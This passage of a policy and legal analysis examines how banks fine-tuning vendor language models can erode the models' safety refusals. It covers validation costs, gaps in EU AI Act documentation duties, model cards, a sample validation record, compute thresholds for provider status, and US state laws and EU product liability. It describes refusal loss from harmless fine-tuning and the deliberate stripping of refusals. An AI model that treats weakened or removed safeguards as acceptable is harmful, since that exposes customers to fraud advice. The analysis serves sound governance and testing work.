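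Building the test costs more than running it. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives a formula for deciding when an AI agent pays for itself in validation, and the same arithmetic applies to other automation. If *C* is the fixed cost, *N* the number of times the bank uses it, *c* the extra cost each time and *r* the cost of a staff hour, it must save more than

(*C* / *N* + *c*) / *r*

hours per use. With a fixed cost of $100,000, $100 per use and $150 an hour, that is 67 hours if the bank uses it ten times and 14 hours if it uses it 50 times. Frequent changes therefore strengthen the case for automating the test. A small bank that changes one chatbot twice a year would do better with a spreadsheet and a fraud investigator.

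Even three hours of reading per change is too much for a bank that retrains nightly. The bank could let software block any release that fails the limits, have people read only the answers in the most dangerous categories, and fully validate the accumulated changes every few months. It would accept some risk between reviews. If it can't do even that, it should probably retrain less often.

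## What must each side write down and hand over?

A bank that fine-tunes a model needs to know which safeguards the fine-tuning might damage, how the provider tested them, and when the provider changes the model. EU law requires providers to give business customers a fair amount of information, but the minimum list leaves out safeguards, safety results and notice of changes. The bank has to keep its own record of what it changed, how the model's refusals changed, and which risks it accepted.

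### What the bank needs from the provider

The bank should first find out which safeguards are in the model's weights, where fine-tuning can weaken them, and which are filters that the bank would lose by running the model on its own machines. A published refusal rate of 97% is hard to use unless the provider states whether its filters were on during the test.

The bank also needs the provider's safety results for each category of harm, with the number of prompts, the scoring method, the standing instructions and the temperature. The bank would still need to test the original model itself, but these results would help it decide what to test. For example, if the provider has no results for unfair lending, the bank has to write its own prompts for that category.

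A provider can't predict how one bank's data will affect refusals, but it could fine-tune its own model on a public dataset such as Dolly and report how many refusals disappeared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) already advises developers of open-weight models to simulate malicious fine-tuning before release, to see what an attacker could get out of the model. A run on harmless data would be a small addition. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless, commonly used datasets can erode safeguards. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so providers can hardly argue that their industry doesn't know about the effect.

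Finally, the bank needs notice of new versions. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* warns that an update can change a model's behaviour and undermine earlier testing if the provider doesn't announce it or let customers stay on a fixed version.

### What EU law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and cover at least the items listed in an annex. This is the text as amended to July 2026, taken from the European Commission's *Article 53*.

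The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists those items, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, size and licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and source of its training and testing data. Providers can show that they comply by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). The Commission's accompanying *Model Documentation Form* marks which answers go to customers and which go only to the authorities.

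| What the bank needs | What Annex XII and the form give customers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the safeguards sit | Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Trained refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Safety tests | Type and source of the testing data | Results, settings and scoring |
| Effects of fine-tuning | Whether the model is itself a modified version of another | Any measured loss of refusals |
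| Version changes | Release date and current documentation | Advance notice |

The form includes a question about how the provider trained the model, and the sample answer mentions training on human preferences. But the provider gives its answer only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. The same applies to the file hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that would let a bank confirm which version the provider had documented.

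Providers have to document more for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are generally the most capable ones. The extra documentation includes evaluation results, adversarial testing and how the provider aligned the model, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the Act online. Again, this information is for the authorities. But the largest providers already have to write down much of what the bank needs, so the cost of producing it isn't a good reason to withhold it.

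A bank can ask for more than the minimum. Under the code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, providers that sign promise to give customers any additional information they need to understand the limitations relevant to their product. Providers normally have 14 days to do this and can still protect trade secrets. A tendency to lose refusals during fine-tuning is a limitation. A provider might reply that the promise covers building a model into a product, not changing its weights. The bank seems to have the better argument, at least against a provider that sells fine-tuning for building products.

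The code is weaker on version changes. Signatories promise to update their documentation for new versions and to keep the old documents for ten years after the model goes on the market. Those records would help in a later dispute, but signatories don't promise to warn customers before a change.

The Act entitles a bank to the least information when it downloads open weights. Article 53(2) exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the duty to give customers documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. A bank can't learn the provider's test results from the weights, which weakens the argument that the exemption is justified because anyone can inspect an open model. A US bank with no EU business probably can't rely on the Act at all, which leaves it with its contract and whatever the provider publishes.

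### Model cards and the proposed Safety Card

For open-weight models, the main published document is usually the model card, a page that describes the model on a hub such as Hugging Face. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, and the more popular models were no better documented than the rest. Safety sections often contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, and did not describe what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed.

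Chae and colleagues also report that 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields, but this is probably an overestimate. The figure appears to come from a word search whose terms include "capabilities", "availability" and "environment". For example, a card that only described a model's capabilities in mathematics would count as mentioning chemical and biological weapons.

One proposal is a standard Safety Card for open-weight models. The developer would list the other models that influenced the model, including any that generated its training data, and describe each stage of safety training. It would also report test results, such as a 95% refusal rate on direct harmful requests, along with the number of prompts, the scorer and the date. The last item would be how little extra training is enough to degrade the safeguards. Disclosing the test results and the amount of training that degrades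 the safeguards would close the most important gaps in Annex XII.

Under the Safety Card's rules, every safety claim applies only to the exact release that the developer tested. A firm that fine-tunes the model has to update or replace the card with new evaluations and mark which sections of the original still hold. It can refer to the original card but can't copy it word for word. In the running example, the vendor's account of its safety training would still be true, but the bank couldn't quote the 97% refusal rate for the chatbot, even if nobody had shown that fine-tuning had done any damage.

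That is a sensible default, but it is too loose about small changes. Chae and colleagues recommend at least a spot check after any fine-tuning, but require a new safety evaluation only after "significant modifications". Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be significant. The card is also meant only for open weights, on the assumption that the provider of a closed model controls how customers use it. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't fit that assumption, because the customer's data changes the weights even though the provider keeps them, so the same rule should apply there.

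There is no evidence yet that the card would reduce harm. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may disclose selectively, and they leave it to future research to measure whether better documentation prevents misuse.

### What happens to documentation after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models tend to come with even less safety information. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a census of 2,688 Hugging Face models adapted from four small base models with one to two billion weights. The researchers kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words associated with fine-tuning or safety, then had another AI model answer four yes-or-no questions about each card.

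| What the card documents | Number of cards | Share of the 1,298 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 82% |
| The fine-tuning method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 28% |
| Safety aims or measures | 147 | 11% |

Only 65 cards documented all four. The 11% figure for safety is too high, because a card that announces the removal of a model's refusals has a "yes" for safety in the researchers' list of examples. Cards for adapted versions of the larger Llama-3.1-8B were only slightly better, with 35% documenting the dataset and 14% documenting safety.

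The researchers then ran 15 public tests on 14 of the small models, including the official chat versions of Llama and Qwen. On average, the eight other Llama models scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the official version, and the four other Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher. The Llama average includes Meta's raw model, which had neither safety training nor fine-tuning for a task. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points.

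Safety notes on the model cards were a poor guide to these results. One Llama model had a note about content safety and had been trained on a content-safety dataset, but scored 14.2 points below the official version. Another with no safety note scored 6.2 points above the official version.

These tests were rough, though. The researchers instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the losses. Three AI judges scored the answers, but in a check on models the researchers had repaired, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. A model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored just 1.9 points below the official version, so either the removal barely worked or the tests failed to detect it.

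A bank that starts from one of these adapted models usually can't find out what data has already changed the model's refusals, so it should test both the official and adapted versions before adding its own training. It also can't assume that the original developer's conditions were passed on with the copy, since Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions don't reliably survive when someone uploads a modified model.

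### The bank's own record

SR 26-2's advice to document, justify and evaluate adjustments doesn't apply to chatbots, but an industry framework does. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finance. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes that it is voluntary and that its intended users include banks and their suppliers. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) expects it to become a reference in examinations and contract negotiations anyway.

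The framework contains 230 control objectives. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by consultants who contributed to the framework, 21 apply at the first of four stages, when a firm has barely started using AI, and all 230 apply at the fourth, when it relies on AI throughout. A customer chatbot would put a bank in at least the third stage. Whether the bank reaches the fourth could depend on whether a fine-tuned vendor model counts as an "internal model", since only the fourth stage covers those. One of the framework's sources is SR 11-7, which the bank supervisors replaced two months after the framework came out.

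KPMG quotes a control, GV-1.1.1, that covers keeping AI policies and procedures in line with laws and contractual obligations as these change. Those obligations would include any conditions the vendor's contract places on fine-tuning. NIST's guidance on generative AI, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MG-3.1-001*, specifically recommends reassessing risk measurements after fine-tuning a third party's model.

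Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* says that many of the controls require a named owner and evidence that should withstand an audit. This helps, but a bank could collect evidence for all 230 objectives without ever counting the model's refusals. A single page with the right entries, including refusal counts, would be more useful for this purpose.

Suppose the bank in the running example downloaded the vendor's weights and, this time, tested the chatbot before launch. Its record might look like this:

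| Entry | What the bank recorded |
|---|---|
| Base version | Vendor's chat model, 70 billion weights, version 2.1; file hash saved |
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about accounts and cards; no power to move money |
| Data | 20,000 customer-service conversations, 10 million tokens; no examples of refusals |
| Method | LoRA adapter, rank 16, one pass over the data; settings and random seed saved |
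| Outer safeguards | Vendor's hosted filters don't come with the download; no replacement yet |
| Safety test | 500 harmful prompts, with the same instructions, temperature and scoring for both versions |
| Before and after | Original refused 485 and tuned version 465; 28 refusals lost, 8 gained |
| Limit | Drop of no more than two percentage points: failed |
| Worst new answers | Three explained how to defeat the identity check |
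| Decision | Head of validation refused release on November 12, 2026; team to add a filter for identity questions and retest the whole chatbot |
| Residual risk | Seven harmful answers that the original also gave, and rare failures that 500 prompts could miss; head of customer service must accept these in writing before any release |

The bank should keep every answer from both versions, not just the totals. If the vendor later disputes the result, the two sides can score the same answers again with a method they both accept. The bank should also record who read the three worst answers.

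The vendor would benefit from seeing part of this record. The bank can send the counts, the failed prompts and the training settings without sending any customer's conversation. If several banks reported that training on customer-service data weakened refusals about identity checks, the vendor could warn the next bank, which no single bank could do.

### Trade secrets

Providers have good reasons not to hand over everything. A detailed description of a filter would help a fraudster get around it, and a rival could copy safety-training data that was expensive to produce. Article 53 protects trade secrets to prevent such copying, but it also requires recipients to keep the information confidential, so the need to keep something from the public doesn't always justify withholding it from a customer.

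The objection is much weaker for the facts the bank needs most. A provider reveals very little about how it built a model by stating that its filters were off during a test, reporting refusal rates by category or announcing a new version. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider could also run its existing safety test on the original model and give the customer the scores for both the original and the fine-tuned model.

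An independent auditor could examine more sensitive material in confidence and report the conclusions to customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* calls for independent assessments at least once a year and for audit policies that cover model updates and retraining. But many of its checks concern policies, staff training and review dates, and an auditor could find all of these in order without measuring the model's refusals. A yearly audit would also miss versions released since the last one. An audit of the provider wouldn't cover the bank's tuned model either, so the bank would still have to test that itself.

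A shared test suite would help more with fine-tuning. If the provider and its customers used the same prompts, settings and scoring, they could compare results without the provider revealing how it trained the model. The main risk is that prompts leak once many firms have them, and developers then train models to pass the test. A neutral body could keep some prompts private and run them on both the original and the fine-tuned model, but the bank would have to give that body access to its chatbot. Banks face much the same frauds, so it would make sense for them to write the prompts on banking fraud together.

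## When does the law treat the firm that fine-tunes as the model's provider?

A bank that fine-tunes a vendor's model rarely becomes its legal provider, and whether it does depends little on whether the model lost safeguards. Under the EU AI Act, the bank would become a provider only if it retrained a general-purpose model on a vast scale or used AI for a sensitive purpose such as credit scoring. California and New York also have laws on AI models, but these apply to the companies that build the largest ones. No AI statute in the EU or these two states clearly requires anyone to check whether the customer-service chatbot in the running example still refuses harmful requests.

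The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is essentially the weights, and a system is the finished product, such as a chatbot with its instructions, filters and web page. A bank that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model will usually be the provider of the system but not of the model. Being the provider of a customer-service chatbot brings few duties, because most of the Act's duties for systems concern those it classes as high-risk.

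### Retraining a general-purpose model

Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when the firm that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

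A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens is 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For the bank's 70 billion weights and 10 million tokens, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Training a LoRA adapter would take somewhat fewer operations, because the original weights stay frozen. If the vendor trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, or 500,000 times what the bank used.

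The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the token counts need to be compared. To meet the criterion, the bank would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, which is ten billion conversations at the average length of its customer-service records.

If a bank does not know how much computing power the vendor used and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of two general thresholds. These are 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 10²³ operations, above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.

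| What the bank knows about the original | Threshold for becoming the provider | Multiple of the bank's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| It took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 |
| Computing power unknown, classed as posing systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 790,000 |
| Computing power unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 7,900 |

Oddly, if the vendor keeps its figures secret, as in the last row, the bank's threshold falls to about a sixtieth of what it would otherwise be. The bank would still have to train on about 79 billion tokens to cross it, far more than a customer-service project needs. A very large bank training on decades of documents could conceivably do so.

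A firm that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties. It has to document the modification and the new training data, but not the whole model. But if the model already posed systemic risk, the firm has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models, including risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting.

Firms that use a modified model only for internal processes are generally exempt. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the conditions for this exemption are vague, because a model used in a back office can gradually become essential to a service for customers. The bank's chatbot wouldn't qualify because customers talk to it directly, but the bank doesn't need the exemption because its fine-tuning is far below the threshold.

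### Why the threshold is so high, and what it misses

The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the guidelines that it set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. According to the guidelines, a modification on this scale probably changes the model enough for authorities and customers to need new documents, and probably uses enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model posed systemic risk, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such heavy retraining would change that risk. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning job takes more computing power on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications may currently qualify, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

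These are sensible reasons for deciding who should document a model, but the computing power used in fine-tuning is almost useless for detecting lost safeguards. Guo and colleagues found that a tiny fine-tuning job can badly damage them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that training runs of about the same size left copies of one model with very different refusal rates, so no threshold based on computing power could have separated the safest copy from the most dangerous one.

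The argument that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications is also weaker for refusals than for capabilities. The losses that Seth and colleagues measured varied so much between models that a vendor could hardly have predicted them for each customer.

Because the criterion is only indicative, a firm might still become the provider after very little training. For example, a firm that deliberately removed the refusals about biological weapons from one of the most capable models would struggle to argue that it hadn't significantly changed the systemic risk. The Commission's questions and answers leave less room for this reading, since they say modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The bank wouldn't become the provider on either reading,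 because a chatbot that explains how to pass an identity check doesn't threaten the Union market as a whole.

Lowering the Commission's threshold would have limited benefit. If the bank became the provider of a general-purpose model, it would have to document its modification, including how it tested the model and what the results were. Unless the model posed systemic risk, the bank wouldn't have to test refusals in particular, so it could comply by accurately describing its tests of accuracy and politeness.

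### High-risk systems and Article 25

Article 25 of the Act sets a separate test that doesn't depend on computing power. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Otherwise, a company that uses someone else's system is a "deployer" with lighter duties.

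Assessing whether an individual is creditworthy is a high-risk purpose, with an exception for detecting fraud. DLA Piper (2026) discusses how far that exception extends under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026. Answering customers' questions about cards and accounts isn't on the list of high-risk purposes.

| What the bank does | Does it become the provider of a high-risk system? |
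|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about cards and accounts | No |
| Fine-tunes a general assistant to recommend loan decisions | Yes, by changing its purpose |
| Retrains a bought credit-scoring system in a way that its vendor planned for and assessed | No, it remains a deployer |
| Fine-tunes that system on a kind of data that its vendor never assessed | Yes, if the change affects compliance with the high-risk rules |

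Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant would fall roughly under the second row, but a bank would be the provider there even without the fine-tuning. In Schnurr's example, a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. The company's status is less clear if employees start asking the chatbot to summarise and compare applications without anyone having decided to use it this way.

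For a system that is already high-risk, the important term is "substantial modification". Before such a system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A later change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Whoever makes such a change must have the system assessed again.

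This definition gives the vendor considerable influence over who is responsible because, as Schnurr notes, the vendor can choose how broad to make the first assessment. If the vendor assesses the system on the assumption that banks will fine-tune it on their own loan records, the vendor remains the provider when they do. If it assesses only the version it ships, a bank that fine-tunes may become the provider. A bank should therefore ask to see what the assessment covers before it buys, because its duties could be very different for two products with identical weights.

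The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is not very precise, and as of June 2026 the Commission had yet to publish its guidance on the subject. Schnurr suggests that the guidance list the kinds of change that might affect compliance, including fine-tuning on different data and two changes to safeguards, replacing filters and changing safety thresholds. Schnurr also raises the idea of checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. This would identify the cumulative change if, for example, a bank's model became slightly less safe with each quarterly retraining.

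On the whole, though, Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that firms aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, would presumably welcome that. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, because repairing a model's refusals also changes the model, and a bank that had to repeat the whole assessment after every repair might put repairs off.

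Even a new assessment might not include a test of refusals. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification didn't affect. That works well for a machine with a new motor, but the bank can't know whether fine-tuning affected the model's refusals until it tests them.

For credit scoring, the bank would carry out the assessment itself, since outside assessors are currently involved only for biometric systems on the high-risk list. The 2026 amendments make bias testing easier. Under strict conditions, a provider may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when other data isn't enough. For example, a bank could use such data to check whether a lending assistant treats applicants differently because of their religion.

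### What the original provider still owes

Once the bank becomes the provider, the vendor no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the bank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this duty more specific. The vendor must supply adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation where the bank needs these to meet its own obligations. This is much more than the minimum documentation under Article 53. A vendor that knows its model tends to lose refusals during fine-tuning would have trouble arguing that this isn't a known limitation. Member states can fine companies that don't cooperate.

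The vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. DLA Piper warns that, under the draft guidelines, a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a general-purpose product out of the high-risk class if the provider advertises it for high-risk uses. The draft addresses classification, not cooperation, but a vendor that promotes its assistant to lenders while its terms forbid use in lending would probably struggle to show that it had "clearly specified" the prohibition.

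A separate rule in Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A bank that downloads an open-weight model to build a lending assistant would seem to need a written agreement with a developer that may never have heard of the bank. Schnurr adds that it's unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk uses must still make such an agreement.

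The Act doesn't appear to require a bank to tell the vendor about a modification either. The vendor could stop being the provider and start owing the bank its cooperation without knowing that the bank had modified the model.

A bank that remains a deployer must monitor the high-risk system it uses. If the bank is subject to EU financial rules on internal governance, it meets this duty by following them, so those rules determine what it must monitor.

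### When the high-risk rules apply

None of Article 25 applies to credit scoring yet. The rules for credit scoring and other listed purposes were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems came out that month and the rest are still in development.

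The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A high-risk system already in service on December 2, 2027 will generally be exempt from the rules until somebody significantly changes its design. A bank could therefore launch a lending assistant in November 2027 and keep it exempt by leaving it alone. If the bank later found that the assistant gave biased advice, it would have to consider whether retraining the assistant would make all the rules apply. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts as a change of design.

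### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. For example, a developer that used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the first run and 0.2 × 10²⁶ for later training would be covered.

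Fine-tuning doesn't make the bank a frontier developer, even if the model was already over the limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law binds companies that "trained or initiated the training of" a frontier model, with extra duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The definition concerns the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use. The bank may well exceed that revenue, but it added only 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations to somebody else's model.

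SB 53 also deals with much larger harms than a bank would normally worry about. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to $1 billion in damage, which is 25,000 times the $40,000 theft in the earlier example. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators narrowed the bill before it passed by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the computing threshold.

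New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing power. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot isn't a frontier developer under either version.

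California nearly adopted a quite different rule in SB 1047, an earlier bill on the most powerful models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under one version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. This amount is 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the one third the Commission later chose, and about seven million times what the bank used.

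The two bills differed more in how they treated fine-tuning below that line. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 1047 covered derivatives of a model and would have required the original developer to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers. Under SB 1047, the developer would therefore have kept some responsibility for models that customers had lightly fine-tuned.

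There is a good argument for holding the original developer responsible, because it is the only company that can make the model's original refusals harder to remove. But a developer that releases open weights can't see what others do with them or take them back, so it might have responded to SB 1047 by not releasing them. The bill was also limited to "critical harms", so it wouldn't have required a vendor to prevent ordinary bank fraud.

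### Who has to retest the bank's chatbot?

Under these laws, the bank has no duty to rerun its 500 harmful prompts after fine-tuning. It isn't the provider of a new general-purpose model, its chatbot isn't a high-risk system, and it isn't a frontier developer. From December 2027, if the bank built a lending assistant for EU customers instead, it would have to assess that system before launch, but mainly for things like accuracy, bias and human oversight.

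The vendor doesn't have a clear duty either. If the bank downloaded the weights, the vendor's duties under the AI Act concern the model it released. Hosted fine-tuning is less clear. The Commission notes in a footnote to its guidelines that it can be unclear whether the customer or the original provider modified the model, and that control of the weights may be an important factor. The vendor has that control in hosted fine-tuning. If the vendor counts as the modifier, the tuned version would arguably be part of the lifecycle of the vendor's own model. If that model poses systemic risk, the vendor must keep assessing and reducing the risk throughout that lifecycle.

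This is probably the best argument that anyone has a statutory duty to test a customer's fine-tuned chatbot. But the duty would cover refusals about biological weapons or large cyberattacks rather than identity checks, and the Commission wants the question of who modified the model decided case by case.

EU law now has one rule that directly concerns missing safeguards, though it doesn't apply to this chatbot. Since December 2, 2026, the Omnibus has prohibited companies from launching AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legislators name refusal training as one such safeguard. Suppose the bank fine-tuned an image generator for its advertising and the model stopped refusing requests for such images. The bank could break the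 law by putting that system into service as its provider without another adequate safeguard, however little computing power it had used.

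## Who pays when a lost safeguard causes harm?

A customer harmed by a fine-tuned chatbot will usually have a stronger claim against the bank than against the vendor, because the bank offered the chatbot to the public and could have tested it. The vendor may also have to pay if someone is physically hurt, especially in the EU, where new product liability rules for software will soon take effect. Product liability law offers little help to a customer who only lost money, so that claim depends on the bank's duties under contract, consumer and lending law. No court has yet decided a case about fine-tuning that weakened a model's safeguards, so these answers come from applying general rules to a new situation.

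### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Each country must pass its own law to carry out the new directive, and some are late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

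The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. It doesn't treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. A vendor could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The better view is probably that a claim over the answer concerns the software that produced it, but courts will have to settle this.

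A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers, so a notice that the chatbot may give harmful answers wouldn't protect the bank.

The bank probably counts as a manufacturer even without fine-tuning, because the term covers anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on one. The vendor's model is then a component of the bank's chatbot. If a defect in the model made the chatbot defective, the vendor is liable alongside the bank.

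Fine-tuning matters more for the vendor's position. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, and the vendor in the running example would cite the original model's 97% refusal rate. But this defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification. A vendor that sells hosted fine-tuning and runs the training job has clearly consented to the modification.

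Open-weight models are a harder case because a licence that expressly allows fine-tuning looks like consent, but a developer that has given its weights away has no control, in the ordinary sense, over what a bank does with them. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone connecting another component merely by making this technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but an express licence goes further than that. If courts read "consent" literally, developers of open-weight models could be liable for a lot of fine-tuning they never see.

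Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a different hazard. The drop in the chatbot's refusal rate increases the risk, but a vendor whose assessment covered lost refusals may have foreseen the change. This rule matters most when a bank buys a finished chatbot and retrains it, because a bank that built its own is a manufacturer anyway.

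Both companies have other defences, but harmless fine-tuning weakens some of them:

| Defence | Who might use it | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The defect arose after the product went on the market | Vendor | Good if the bank fine-tuned without the vendor's consent, poor if the vendor hosted the job |
| The design of the finished product caused the defect, not the component | Vendor | Plausible if the bank chose the training data and added no filters |
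| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time | Either | Poor, because Qi and colleagues published the effect in 2023 and a 500-prompt test can detect it |
| The defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect | A company that modified a finished product | Doubtful, because fine-tuning can affect any of the model's answers |

The defence about scientific knowledge depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a bank can't rely on it just because it hadn't read the research.

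If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Suppose the damages are €300,000 and the bank is two-thirds responsible. The customer could collect everything from the vendor, which would then have to seek €200,000 from the bank under national law. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The damages can be reduced if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, was involved.

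Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A bank that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software even though the developer isn't. It is unclear how far this exemption would help a large company that gives away model weights but makes money from related services.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, identifies the directive as the source of liability for companies that deploy models stripped of their safeguards by fine-tuning, since such changes usually fall below the AI Act's threshold for modifiers. This is right for physical injuries, but the directive covers much less of the harm that banks are likely to cause.

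### Losses the directive doesn't cover

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It covers financial losses that result from these harms, such as lost wages after an injury. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination by themselves.

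The directive doesn't cover bad pension advice, an unfair refusal of credit or money stolen from an account. Seth and colleagues' biased credit-risk assistant could therefore do serious harm without giving anyone a claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. People can still sue under other national laws, but they usually have to prove a breach of contract or some other fault.

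The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act isn't much of a substitute, because it doesn't give injured people a right to compensation.

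### Negligence and defective products in the United States

US liability law is mostly state law, and it varies. An injured customer would usually claim negligence, strict product liability or both.

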